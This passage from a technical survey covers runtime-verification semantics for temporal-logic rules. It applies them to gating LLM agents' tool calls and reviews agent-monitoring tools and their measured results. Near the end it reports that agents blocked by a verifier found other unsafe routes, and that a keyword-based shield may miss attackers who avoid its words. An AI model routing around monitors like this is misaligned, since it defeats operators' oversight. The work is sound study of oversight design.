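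### Several monitors with partial views

RV-LTL assumes one monitor that sees every fact. If several monitors each see only part of a step, they may need more verdicts to convey the same result. *On the Number of Opinions Needed for Fault-Tolerant Run-Time Monitoring*, by Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers (2014), studies how many verdicts they need. *Decentralized Asynchronous Crash-Resilient Runtime Verification*, by Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues, extends the question to LTL.

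In this setting, each monitor writes the facts it has observed to a shared memory and reads what the others have written. Monitors run at different speeds and any of them may crash, so none can safely wait for another. Each outputs a verdict based on the facts it has at that point. An outside observer collects these verdicts and has to work out which RV-LTL verdict a single monitor with the combined view would have given.

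P2 already causes trouble with two monitors. Monitor A sees when the agent takes the lock, and monitor B sees when it releases it. Both treat facts they don't know as false. Compare two possible first steps:

| First step | A knows | A outputs | B knows | B outputs | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lock only | both facts | ⊥p | no release | ⊤p | ⊥p |
| lock and unlock | lock taken | ⊥p | both facts | ⊤p | ⊤p |

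In the first row, B reads the memory before A writes to it, and in the second, A reads before B writes. The outputs are identical but the correct verdicts are opposite, so the outsider can't get both right, even knowing which monitor gave which verdict.

The difficulty comes from how often the verdict on P2 can change as a monitor learns more about the same step. The finite-trace reading is true when neither fact is known. It becomes false when the monitor learns that the agent took the lock, and true again when the monitor learns that the agent also released the lock. The alternation number of a formula is the largest number of such changes for the latest step of any trace. It is 2 for P2 and 1 for P3, and it can't exceed the number of atomic facts in the formula.

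Bonakdarpour and colleagues solve the problem by numbering the presumptive verdicts ⊤₀, ⊥₀, ⊤₁, ⊥₁, and so on. The number counts the verdict changes that can lead up to the monitor's current information, and the outsider follows the verdict with the highest number. In the first row of the table, A now outputs ⊥₁ and B outputs ⊤₀, so the result is ⊥p. In the second row, A outputs ⊥₁ and B outputs ⊤₂, so the result is ⊤p. This works because the monitor that reads last has all the information the others had when they read. If its verdict differs from theirs, at least one more change has occurred, so its number is higher.

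The alternation number then gives bounds on the number of verdicts:

- For a condition on a single state with alternation number k, k + 1 verdicts are enough, as *Asynchronous Fault-Tolerant Language Decidability for Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems* (2025) summarises the 2014 result.
- For an LTL formula with alternation number k, 2⌈k/2⌉ + 4 verdicts are enough. (⌈k/2⌉ is k/2 rounded up. The count is this low because ⊤ᵢ can outrank ⊥ᵢ, which lets two successive changes share a number.)
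- For every even k there is an LTL formula with alternation number k for which k verdicts are too few, provided there are more than k monitors.

The general bound for P2 is thus six verdicts. A rule for two separate requests and their acknowledgements has alternation number 4, and eight verdicts are enough. Bonakdarpour and colleagues state that no method with four verdicts works for this rule, whatever the monitors exchange. Their proof doesn't quite establish this, because it concerns a different family of formulas and needs more than four monitors, while their example has only two monitors.

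This is the only proposal in this section that refines RV-LTL in the strict sense, since removing the numbers gives back RV-LTL's four verdicts. The numbers only rank the monitors by how much information each has about the present step, and add nothing about the future of the run.

The guarantee requires all the monitors to finish their exchange before the system takes its next step, and the result is certain to be correct only for steps during which no monitor crashes. The guarantee also assumes that monitors never send false information. A crashed monitor sends nothing, so one settled verdict from any other monitor is conclusive. *On the Solvability of Sound Distributed Verification under Byzantine Faults* (2026) drops this assumption, so the outsider has to wait for enough matching verdicts.

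*Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) proves that, for properties whose evidence comes from at least two machines, adding verdicts can't make up for evidence that never reaches any monitor. If a report can get lost, a run in which an event happened may look identical to one in which it didn't. A monitor then can't always give a definite answer on time without risking a false alarm or a false all-clear.

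### An unknown future and an unclear past

Suppose that one machine records the agent's deployment and another records the approval, and their clocks disagree. P1 is settled as true if the approval came first and as false if the deployment did. The monitor has a record of both events, but no later step will reveal their order. An assumption-based monitor that allows for both orders outputs ?, and waiting won't change that. It also outputs ? before either event has happened, when waiting may still settle P1.

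Chai and Schlingloff's *System Monitoring with a Five-valued LTL* proposes a semantics for both kinds of uncertainty, an unknown future and an inaccurate observation. In a conference version (2014), the observation is inaccurate because the order of causally unrelated events is unknown without a global clock, as in the example. The journal version covers more generally any observation that is inaccurate because the monitor's designers lack details of the system. Both versions compute the verdicts by rewriting the formula and apply the method to a railway case study. RV-LTL does not cover inaccurate observations, since its presumptive verdicts assume that the monitor has recorded the trace completely and in the right order.

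## Formulas on which the domains give different verdicts

The verdict on a rule can depend on the domain, even when the trace is complete and accurate. For the agent's three rules, the domains differ only in how much detail they give. But they conflict on some short formulas, and for one formula, two domains give opposite settled verdicts on the same trace. In the table, p is any atomic fact, and "any" means any trace with at least one step.

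| Formula | Trace so far | FLTL | LTL₃ | RV-LTL | PS/CS/CV/PV | FLTL₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | no approval or deployment | true | ? | ⊤p | CS | ⊤p |
| P2 | lock held | false | ? | ⊥p | CV | ⊥p |
| P3 | report filed | true | true | ⊤ | PS | ⊤ |
| X true | one step | false | true | ⊤ | CV | ⊥p |
| G X true | any | false | true | ⊤ | PV | ⊥p |
| G X p | p at every step | false | ? | ⊥p | PV | ⊥p |
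| GF p ∧ GF ¬p | any | false | ? | ⊥p | PV | ⊥p |
| FG p ∨ FG ¬p | any | true | ? | ⊤p | PS | ⊤p |
| F(p ∧ ¬p) | any | false | false | ⊥ | PV | ⊥p |

The verdicts differ because the semantics differ in whether continuations are finite or infinite, whether the monitor must detect an outcome as soon as it is inevitable, and whether an open verdict describes the trace at its current end or the run in the limit.

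### Runs that end and runs that never do

The formula X true requires only that a second step exist. After one step, it is false in FLTL but true in LTL₃, so RV-LTL gives ⊤, while FLTL₄ gives ⊥p. With finite continuations, the verdict is CV, because the run violates the formula if it stops now and satisfies it if it takes one more step. After the second step, CV changes to PS and FLTL₄'s verdict changes to ⊤, while RV-LTL stays at ⊤.

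Bauer and colleagues found any verdict other than ⊤ counterintuitive for this formula. They argue that in runtime verification "it is clear that there will be a next state", even if nobody knows yet what it will be. The business-process monitors are instead designed on the assumption that every run ends, so a run may stop after one step.

If "always" is put in front, the disagreement becomes permanent. G X true requires every step to have a successor, so it means that the run never ends. The two domains settle it as follows:

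1. Every infinite sequence satisfies G X true. LTL₃ therefore gives true after any trace, and RV-LTL gives ⊤.
2. On a finite trace with at least one step, X true is false at the last step, so G X true is false.
3. Any finite continuation only moves the last step further along. The formula is false on the extended trace for the same reason, so the verdict is PV.

Both verdicts are final, and each is correct for the runs its domain allows. G X true in effect expresses the assumption behind RV-LTL. Its negation, F Xʷ false, means that some step has no successor, which is the assumption behind the business-process verdicts. The verdict for this negation is ⊥ in RV-LTL but PS with finite continuations.

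The automaton for G X true accepts only the empty trace, which satisfies the formula because it has no positions to check. The start state is accepting, and every step from it leads to a non-accepting state that the run can never leave. A monitor that evaluates the empty trace therefore outputs CS before the run begins and PV after any first step.

An engineer is unlikely to write G X true, but G X p is a plausible rule. It requires p to hold at every step from the second on, and in LTL it is equivalent to X G p. Even if p holds at every step, RV-LTL gives ⊥p, as Morgenstern and colleagues complained. With finite continuations, the verdict is PV from the first step, because G X p is false on every non-empty finite trace. A monitor would then report a permanent violation even though p has held at every step. On the same run, X G p gets CV after the first step and CS from the second, and G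 Xʷ p gets CS throughout. When moving a rule from LTL to a monitor for finite runs, it is therefore worth looking for strong nexts inside an "always". A satisfiability check before the run will also find the problem, provided that it excludes the empty trace.

The literature uses the name RV-LTL for both finite and infinite traces, which makes the two domains easy to confuse. Winkler and colleagues call PS, CS, CV and PV "the RV-LTL semantics", although they note that RV-LTL was originally a logic for infinite traces. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* also presents its verdicts as those of RV-LTL. Two tools that claim to implement RV-LTL can therefore give opposite final verdicts on G X true. A set of slides by Leucker (2013) distinguishes the domains more clearly, with separate headings in its outline for anticipation over non-completed words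 and over infinite words.

### Truth at the end and truth in the limit

The formula GF p ∧ GF ¬p requires p to hold infinitely often and to fail infinitely often. With "on" for p, it is the rule that a light must keep flashing. It contains no next operator, but the two four-valued domains still disagree about it:

1. On a finite trace, GF p is true exactly when p holds at the last step, and GF ¬p exactly when p fails there.
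2. No step can meet both conditions, so the conjunction is false on every non-empty finite trace. With finite continuations, the verdict is PV from the first step.
3. Among the infinite continuations, one in which p alternates satisfies the formula, and one in which p always holds violates it. LTL₃ therefore gives ?, and RV-LTL uses the finite-trace reading and gives ⊥p.

On an infinite run in which p alternates, a monitor that considers only finite continuations reports a permanent violation after every step, although the run obeys the rule. RV-LTL gives ⊥p (presumably false) after every step, which is also the wrong presumption but leaves open the possibility that the run will obey the rule.

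The negation of this formula is FG p ∨ FG ¬p, for which RV-LTL outputs ⊤p on every trace. With finite continuations the verdict is PS, since every finite run ends with p either true or false. If all runs end, PS is correct, but there is no reason to monitor the formula because it excludes no run.

An engineer who wants a light to flash during a finite run needs a rule that finite runs can obey or break. One possibility is G((on → Xʷ ¬on) ∧ (¬on → Xʷ on)), which requires the light to change at every step. As long as the light does this, the verdict is ⊤p in RV-LTL, FLTL₄, and CS with finite continuations. The first time the light stays the same for two consecutive steps, the verdict becomes permanently false in all three domains. This rule is stricter than the original, which allows the light to stay on for any finite time.

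### Outcomes that are already inevitable

In the last row of the table, unlike the others, finite and infinite continuations lead to the same result. Only FLTL₄, which does not examine continuations, leaves the outcome of F(p ∧ ¬p) open. In *General Anticipatory Monitoring for Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez describe the general case, in which a monitor waits because the verdict seems to depend on future inputs, even though that verdict is already inevitable.

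Impartiality without anticipation is useful beyond LTL. *Impartiality and Anticipation for Monitoring of Visibly Context-free Properties*, by Decker, Leucker and Thoma, gives a four-valued impartial semantics for the future fragment of CaRet, a logic that extends LTL by matching each call with its return. Unfolding the formula yields an automaton directly, as it does for LTL.

FLTL₄ has one advantage over both anticipatory domains in that its settled verdicts are correct whether or not the run ends. Strong satisfaction carries over to every extension of a trace, finite or infinite, so wherever FLTL₄ gives ⊤, RV-LTL gives ⊤ and the business-process verdict is PS. By negation, wherever FLTL₄ gives ⊥, RV-LTL gives ⊥ and the business-process verdict is PV. The open verdicts of FLTL₄ can still conflict with a settled verdict of RV-LTL. For X true after one step, FLTL₄ gives ⊥p and RV-LTL gives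 ⊤.

The 2008 report states the maxims of impartiality and anticipation for infinite continuations, while *Runtime Verification*, a university course by Leucker and Stolz, states them for "possibly infinite" ones. If this phrase covers both finite and infinite continuations, the verdict on G X true must stay open after every trace, since finite continuations violate the formula and infinite ones satisfy it. Under that reading, the ⊤ of RV-LTL and the PV of the business-process monitors both break impartiality. FLTL₄ satisfies impartiality but fails anticipation on F(p ∧ ¬p).

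A semantics could meet both maxims in this wording by giving ⊤ only where RV-LTL gives ⊤ and the business-process verdict is PS, and ⊥ only where those verdicts are ⊥ and PV. It could use the finite-trace reading to choose between ⊤p and ⊥p in the remaining cases. Such a monitor would output ⊥p for G X true and ⊥ for F(p ∧ ¬p). However, Leucker and Stolz probably did not have this in mind, because a later slide of theirs defines a run as an infinite word, which gives the maxims their 2008 meaning again.

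### Rules on which the two four-valued domains agree

RV-LTL and the business-process domain agree when their respective verdicts are ⊤ and PS, ⊤p and CS, ⊥p and CV, or ⊥ and PV. They agreed at every step of the agent's trace, and for P1, P2 and P3 they provably agree on every non-empty trace.

The first part applies to any formula φ without a next operator. The finite-trace verdict on such a formula equals the LTL verdict on the sequence in which the last step repeats forever. Suppose RV-LTL gives φ the verdict ⊤ after the trace u, and let w be any finite continuation. Repeating the last step of uw forever gives an infinite continuation of u, which must satisfy φ. So φ is true on uw under the finite-trace reading. This holds for every w, so the business-process verdict is PS. By the same argument, ⊥ implies PV.

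This leaves only two possible disagreements for formulas without "next": ⊤p with PS, and ⊥p with PV. In both cases, all continuations that eventually repeat one step forever have the same outcome, and some other continuation has the opposite one. FG p ∨ FG ¬p and its negation are examples.

The second part excludes these two cases if, on every infinite run, the finite-trace reading of the rule is correct at infinitely many steps. Suppose the verdict after u is PS. Then the finite-trace reading is true at every later step of every infinite continuation. By the condition, it is correct at infinitely many of these steps, so every infinite continuation satisfies the rule and RV-LTL gives ⊤ rather than ⊤p. The case of PV is analogous.

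The agent's rules meet the condition:

- The finite-trace reading of P1 is true until an unapproved deployment and false forever after one, so it is right from some step on.
- The reading of P3 is false until a report and true forever after one.
- If an infinite run obeys P2, no release is pending at infinitely many steps, and the reading is true at each of them. If the run violates P2, the agent at some point takes the lock and never releases it, and the reading is false from then on.

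The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The two domains agree on the two-lock rule after every trace. The agent can always release both locks or take one and keep it, so the business-process verdict is never PS or PV and the RV-LTL verdict is never ⊤ or ⊥. But on the run where the agent keeps exchanging two locks, the finite-trace reading of the rule is false at every step, although the run obeys the rule. Agreement between the domains is therefore no evidence that their shared verdict is right about an infinite run.

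Formulas with a next operator can also get matching verdicts. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* works through X(a → Xʷ b). The formula requires a second step, and if a holds there, b must hold at the third step unless the run has ended. After one step, the verdicts are CV and ⊥p. If a holds at the second step, they change to CS and ⊤p, and the verdict becomes final in both domains at the third step. If a does not hold at the second step, the verdict is permanently true in both domains from that step.

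### What one verdict reveals about another

An RV-LTL verdict determines the LTL₃ verdict. Bauer and colleagues give the translation, which keeps ⊤ and ⊥ and replaces both ⊤p and ⊥p with ?. An RV-LTL verdict does not determine the finite-trace reading, because RV-LTL uses that reading only when the LTL₃ verdict is ?. For example, the RV-LTL verdict on X true is ⊤ after both one step and two, but the finite-trace reading is false after one step and true after two. The RV-LTL monitor still computes both the LTL₃ verdict and the finite-trace reading, so an engineer who needs the reading can get it by changing the monitor's outputs.

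The business-process verdicts, by contrast, determine the finite-trace reading but not the LTL₃ verdict. The finite-trace reading is true for PS and CS and false for CV and PV. After one step, three formulas with the verdict PV have different LTL₃ verdicts: true for G X true, ? for GF p ∧ GF ¬p, and false for F(p ∧ ¬p).

A verdict in either four-valued domain does not always determine the verdict in the other. The next table gives an example for every pair of verdicts that can occur together, with the RV-LTL verdicts in the rows.

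| | PS | CS | CV | PV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⊤ | P3 after the report | Xʷ X true after one step | X true after one step | G X true |
| ⊤p | FG p ∨ FG ¬p | P1 before approval or deployment | – | – |
| ⊥p | – | – | P3 before the report | GF p ∧ GF ¬p |
| ⊥ | F Xʷ false | Xʷ false after one step | X Xʷ false after one step | P1 after an unapproved deployment |

The four empty cells are impossible because ⊤p requires the finite-trace reading to be true and ⊥p requires it to be false. In the top and bottom rows, every business-process verdict is possible. The less familiar formulas in these rows are about the length of the run. For example, Xʷ false means that the run has exactly one step, and X Xʷ false means that it has exactly two. Every infinite run violates both, so RV-LTL gives ⊥ from the start, but each formula is true at the end of a finite run of the right length.

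For formulas without next operators, only six of the twelve combinations are possible, because ⊤ occurs only with PS and ⊥ only with PV. The RV-LTL verdict then determines the finite-trace reading, which is true for ⊤ and ⊤p and false for ⊥p and ⊥. The business-process verdict still does not determine the LTL₃ verdict, since PS can occur with true, as for P3 after the report, or with ?, as for FG p ∨ FG ¬p.

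The FLTL₄ verdict determines the finite-trace reading of every formula, which is again true for ⊤ and ⊤p and false for ⊥p and ⊥. This is why Leucker can build an RV-LTL monitor by running an LTL₃ monitor in parallel with a monitor for either FLTL or FLTL₄. But the FLTL₄ verdict does not determine the LTL₃ verdict. After one step without a report, X true, P3 and F(p ∧ ¬p) all get ⊥p, but their LTL₃ verdicts are true, ? and false respectively. Even together, the other four domains do not determine the FLTL₄ verdict, which depends on how the engineer wrote the formula. After any non-empty trace, each of the other four gives F(p ∧ ¬p) the same verdict as the constant "false", whereas FLTL₄ gives ⊥p to the first and ⊥ to the second.

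## Judging an agent run that may be stopped at any step

A supervisor who can stop the agent after any step needs to know two things about each rule: whether the run would obey it if it ended now, and whether further steps could change that. The four business-process verdicts combine the two answers:

| If the run ends now | Further steps could change this | No further step can change this |
|---|---|---|
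| it obeys the rule | CS | PS |
| it breaks the rule | CV | PV |

RV-LTL answers the first question correctly whenever its verdict is ⊤p or ⊥p, because both come from the finite-trace reading. Its settled verdicts come from infinite continuations, so they can be wrong about a run that stops. The opposite verdicts on G X true are an artificial case, but a rule that someone might really want has the same problem. Suppose that a deployment must not be the agent's last step, so that the agent is still running when the first errors come in:

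G(deploy → X true).

Every infinite run obeys this rule, so RV-LTL gives ⊤ from the first step. A supervisor who relies on that verdict and stops the agent right after a deployment breaks the rule. With finite continuations, the verdict is CV after each step in which the agent deploys and CS after every other step, so the supervisor can see when to wait.

This advantage disappears for rules without a next operator, such as P1, P2 and P3, because for them ⊤ occurs only with PS and ⊥ only with PV.

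The answer to the second question is also limited, because CS and CV may already be final in practice. In the step budget example, P2 can get CV when the agent no longer has time to release the lock. PS and PV remain correct even when some continuations are impossible, because they hold for all continuations.

A further difficulty is that the finite-trace reading treats all stops alike, whereas agents stop for different reasons.

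### Four reasons for stopping

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, survey 38 studies of agents built on large language models (LLMs). They judge an agent's plan by the finite-trace reading, because a plan is a finite sequence. This is convincing when the agent carries out the whole plan, but less so when somebody stops the run early, because the stopped run is still the beginning of a longer one, even though the rest will never happen.

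The distinctions below are reasoned from the definitions, not taken from a published monitor. It helps to separate the state a stop leaves behind from how the agent behaved. That state does not depend on the reason for the stop. If the run ends after step 5, the repository is left locked and someone has to unlock it, and the finite-trace reading correctly gives false for P2.

Whether the held lock counts against the agent depends on why the run stopped. If the agent declared its work finished, it chose when to stop, so the lock is its failure. The lock is also its failure if it ran out of a budget it knew about, since it should have kept enough steps in reserve. A crash is a failure of the system as a whole, but it counts against the agent's conduct only if the agent caused it. If an operator interrupts the agent one step after it took the lock, the agent has done nothing wrong. Reaching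 a limit that the agent could not see is closer to an interruption.

The weak view of truncated traces suits this last case, which resembles a simulation that ends too early. On the agent's trace, the weak view, the neutral view (the finite-trace reading) and the strong view count a stop as a failure after these steps:

| View | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | none | none | none |
| Neutral | none | 1, 2, 5 | 1, 2, 3 |
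| Strong | 1 | all five | 1, 2, 3 |

P2 is unmet after three of the five steps, and only the neutral view fails it after exactly those three. The strong view also fails P2 after steps 3 and 4, when the lock is free, because the agent might take it again. The strong view is therefore useless for judging a stopped run, though it does show when a rule no longer needs monitoring, as with P1 from step 2 on.

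Under the weak view, an interrupted agent that still holds a lock passes P2 however long it has held it. Adding a deadline to the rule fixes this. If the agent has to release the lock within three steps, it passes under the weak view if it still holds a lock it took two steps before the interruption, but fails if it took the lock four steps before. When an operator interrupts a run, applying the weak view to a rule with a deadline therefore gives a reasonable judgement of the agent's conduct, while the neutral view on P2 still shows what needs cleaning up.

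### How much notice the agent needs

Instead of excusing a badly timed stop, one could require that no stop is ever badly timed. The requirement, again derived here from the definitions, is that the finite-trace reading must be true after every step. For P2 this has a drastic consequence:

1. Suppose the agent takes the lock at some step and the run stops there.
2. That step is now the last, so F unlock is true only if the same step also contains unlock.
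3. Every step with lock must therefore contain unlock as well, which is the rule G(lock → unlock).
4. Conversely, a run that obeys G(lock → unlock) never has a release pending, so it satisfies P2 after every step.

"Safe to stop at every step" thus turns P2 into G(lock → unlock). Each step in the example has only one event, so the agent could never take the lock. Even if it could take and release the lock in one step, it could not hold the lock while it worked. P3 would require the agent to file its report in the first step, before it had done anything to report. Only P1 stays the same, because every prefix of a run that obeys P1 also obeys P1.

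A more useful requirement gives the agent some time to wind down. Let d(u) be the smallest number of further steps the agent could take to make the run u satisfy the rule. This number is 0 if the run satisfies the rule now and infinite if the agent can no longer satisfy it. A run is safe to stop with k steps' notice if d(u) ≤ k after every step. Setting k = 0 gives the strict requirement.

What the agent is able to do matters here. If any sequence of steps were possible, one step would always be enough to release the lock, and P2 would be safe to stop with one step's notice whatever the agent did. Suppose instead that a release can come two steps after the lock at the earliest, as in the budget example, and that the agent can file a report in between. The distances are then:

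| After step | Event | P2 | P3 | All three rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lock | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | approve | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | unlock | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | report | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | lock | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Two steps' notice before a stop is enough for this run. After step 2, P2 and P3 each need one more step, but together they need two because each step holds only one event. The monitor must therefore compute the distance from the conjunction of the rules, for the same reason that detecting a conflict between rules requires a global monitor.

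Under this requirement, the agent may hold the lock for a thousand steps as long as it could release it within two, so there is no deadline for the release.

The distances are easy to compute from the automaton for the finite domain. Accepting states get 0, and a backward search from them gives every other state the length of its shortest path to an accepting state. A PV state gets infinity because it has no such path. A CV state gets a positive number, which measures how far away the repair is. The search should use only moves the agent can make by itself. If a rule required a reviewer's approval after each deployment, for instance, a path through that approval would depend on the reviewer being there.

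Notice helps only if the agent acts on it. Once the operator has given notice, a monitor can enforce this by allowing a step only if the distance after it is no greater than the number of steps left. If the run has a step budget, the monitor can apply the same check from the start. With a budget of six steps, retaking the lock at step 5 would leave a distance of 2 with one step left, so the monitor would block it. A crash comes without notice, and no rule for the agent can help. The lock would have to expire on its own, or another program would have to release it.

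### Which verdict should trigger which response

An LLM agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a program or to read or change data. A monitor can therefore act as a gate. Before a call runs, the monitor adds it to the trace, computes the verdict, and allows or blocks the call.

A gate that blocks on ⊥p as well as ⊥ would make P2 unworkable. Taking the lock changes the verdict to ⊥p, so the gate would never allow it. P3 gets ⊥p until the report arrives, so the gate would block every call except the report. Such a gate allows only calls that leave the rule satisfied, which for these rules is the same as the requirement of zero notice.

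A gate that blocks only on PV, or ⊥, lets the agent take the lock but never objects to anything under P2. The remedy is to treat the end of the run as something the agent proposes, like a call:

| Verdict | On a proposed call | When the agent wants to finish | When an operator wants to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS | allow, and stop watching the rule | allow | stop at once |
| CS | allow | allow | stop at once |
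| CV | allow, and remind the agent | send it back to finish the obligation | give notice if the danger permits |
| PV | block | record the violation and alert someone | stop, unless another rule still needs winding down |

The last column gives only a default. For example, an agent that is deploying unapproved code should stop immediately even if it holds the lock, because someone else can release the lock.

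A reminder works best if it names what is missing. The formula that remains after progression contains this information. In *Live LTL Progress Tracking*, Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026) propose another way to get it, which is to label every part of the formula true, false or open at every step. They designed the method for training agents by reinforcement learning and give only a small worked example. Like FLTL₄, the method may label a contradiction open.

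A gate that blocks calls also needs a rule for whether the trace records attempted calls or only their effects. Suppose the agent tries to deploy at step 1 and the gate stops it. If the trace records attempts, P1 is PV from then on, and a gate that blocks on PV will refuse every later call, including a deployment that a reviewer has approved. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, calls this fail-stop behaviour and contrasts it with a recoverable gate, which judges the current request against the effects that took place. Under the recoverable gate, P1 is still CS because the blocked deployment never happened. A separate monitor can record the attempt for an audit. Resetting the monitor after each refusal does not work in general, because it could also erase an approval that later calls depend on.

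Ferrando proves that the completed effects of a run always obey a safety rule if every effect passes through the gate, the system checks and carries out effects one at a time, the gate rejects every effect that would break the rule, and neither a rejected call nor a failed check releases an effect. The proof also requires that every beginning of a permitted run be permitted. P1 meets this requirement but P2 does not, so P2 still needs the check at the end of the run.

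### What agent monitors output

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which handles the two questions at different times. During the run, it checks only whether the outcome can still be good. It translates the trace, the proposed call and all the rules into one logical formula and gives it to a solver, a program that searches for a way to make the formula true. The call goes through if the solver finds some finite way to complete the run within the rules. Agent-C therefore allows a call if the verdict is PS, CS or CV and blocks it if the verdict is PV.

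One of the paper's example rules is P2 with files in place of locks, so an agent that opens a file must later close it. Agent-C lets the agent open the file because it could still close it later. When the model tries to end the session, Agent-C instead checks whether the trace already obeys the rules. It marks the end as safe if so and as an error if calls may still be pending. The error mark does not send the agent back to close the file, so the session ends with the file still open.

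Agent-C checks all the rules together, so it can detect when they cannot all be satisfied. It also discards any call for which the solver does not confirm a possible completion, so an undecided case counts as a refusal.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which starts from the four finite-trace verdicts but shows only three values. Each rule is a contract with an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. The value is IDLE if the assumption is permanently violated, FAIL if the guarantee is permanently violated and the assumption is not, and ACTIVE otherwise. With P2 as the guarantee and no assumption, the contract is ACTIVE after each of the five steps, whether or not the agent holds the lock. During the run, ACTIVE is therefore no more informative about P2 than the verdict ? in LTL₃.

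ContrAgent lists the obligations still pending and prompts the agent to carry them out, which is the response suggested above for CV. If any obligation remains unmet when the session ends, the contract becomes FAIL. The definition doesn't account for why the obligation is unmet, so an agent interrupted by an operator gets the same FAIL as one that forgot the lock.

ContrAgent gives up some anticipation for speed. It uses formula progression and reports a permanent violation only when the remaining formula simplifies to false, which may happen late. It tests for conflicts between contracts before the run but checks each contract separately during it, so a conflict like the one in the ticket-booking example could go unnoticed until one of the rules fails.

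*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) also checks rules both during the run and after it ends. Its online gate acts only on definitive violations and leaves "eventually" rules to an evaluation of the finished trace. That evaluation gives a score between 0 and 1, the weighted share of rules that the trace satisfies. The score depends on the trace and on totals such as the number of calls, so an interruption lowers it as much as negligence does if both leave the same obligations open.

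Ferrando's system, AgenticRV, lets several monitors of different kinds control one agent. It translates their outputs into common verdicts such as permit, reject, inconclusive and error, which a policy then turns into an action. These verdicts concern the current request, so they do not map one to one onto verdicts on a whole run. For example, a CV for P2 should become "permit". If an engineer translated the ? of LTL₃ into "inconclusive" and chose a policy that blocks whenever there is no usable verdict, the agent could do nothing under P2.

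*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield for military planning agents that borrows the four symbols of RV-LTL but changes the meaning of two. In the shield, ⊥p means that the evidence for a violation is heuristic, such as a suspicious word in a cargo list. An operator can block on ⊥ alone and refer ⊥p to a person, or block on both. Blocking on both is harmless here, unlike for P2, because all the shield's rules concern the past or the present and none leaves an obligation open. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that rules about the future would need two separate scales, one for truth and one for confidence.

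The symbol ⊥p means different things in different tools, so a policy moved from one to another can block the wrong actions. ContrAgent's paper uses ⊥p for a permanent violation, so "block on ⊥p" is right for ContrAgent. For the military shield, the same instruction is a cautious choice. Under RV-LTL, where ⊥p means "presumably false", it would forbid taking locks.

### What the experiments measured

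The most direct test of a gate on live agents comes from Xiao and colleagues. They used SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures, some of which permit the customer's request and some of which forbid it. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 40 tasks in each of seven domains:

| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
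|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second LLM as judge of each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

ContrAgent's advantage grew with the number of rules. On permitted tasks with ten or more constraints, the agent completed only 18% with the procedure in its prompt and all of them under ContrAgent. With a weaker model, prompting blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks while ContrAgent still blocked 98%, though it completed fewer permitted tasks (68%).

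Xiao and colleagues applied the same contracts to recorded runs of 23 models. The contracts caught about 75% of the unsafe runs overall and only 54.7% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, so the 98% is not a general detection rate. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gap to missing contracts rather than to misread events. False alarms were rare, below 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models.

They also judged finished runs on τ²-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer under a written policy. The benchmark's own score depends only on the final state of a database. Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but for every one of these tasks it broke a rule in at least one attempt. Most of this came from one rule against messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks with four successful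 and compliant attempts rose to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains. A count of violated rules can thus depend heavily on one minor rule.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, an earlier version of that benchmark, and on 34 adversarial tasks of their own. The agents' conformance to the tool-use policies rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Perfect conformance was expected given their soundness theorem, so the rise in the share of tasks completed within the policy is more informative. That share rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. When Agent-C refuses a call, it makes the model generate another, which may explain why the refusals did not cause more tasks to fail.

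A survey by Dantas and colleagues describes a τ-bench study in which a verifier blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is one study, and the survey gives the lowest grade of certainty to seven of the field's nine main claims.

The gate's response to violations also affected compliance in Elkoussy and Perez's experiments. They ran seven models on twelve kinds of multi-step task, with 360 runs per model in each setting. In one setting, the gate blocked a violating call with a warning but let it through if the model repeated it unchanged. This improved compliance for five of the seven models. In another, the gate ended the run after three violations of the same rule, and four of the seven models had their worst compliance. Elkoussy and Perez explain that a terminated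 agent cannot recover. Because the monitor ends the run, the agent loses the chance to meet its remaining obligations. Used as a reward in training, the same score raised a small model's accuracy by 38 percentage points and its compliance by 17.5 on unfamiliar task patterns.

Ferrando's experiment tests the architecture under controlled conditions and does not measure how agents behave. A script made 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe. A temporal monitor, which checked for recent approvals and checkpoints, and a monitor that checked the contents of reports each let two unsafe requests through. Together they stopped all six without blocking any of the 28 safe ones. A second experiment showed that a monitor's verdicts depend heavily on the information it receives. Without data on which incident an approval belonged to, the monitor let an unsafe report through because of an approval for another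 incident. Without any data on approvals, it blocked both legitimate reports.

Kekatos and colleagues tested the military shield in two simulated missions, each with nine attacks and nine harmless runs. They report that every attack succeeded without the shield and none succeeded when it blocked on both ⊥ and ⊥p. The shield blocked none of the harmless runs. The detector behind ⊥p is a fixed list of words, so the result shows that the parts work together but doesn't show that the detector would stop an attacker who avoids those words.

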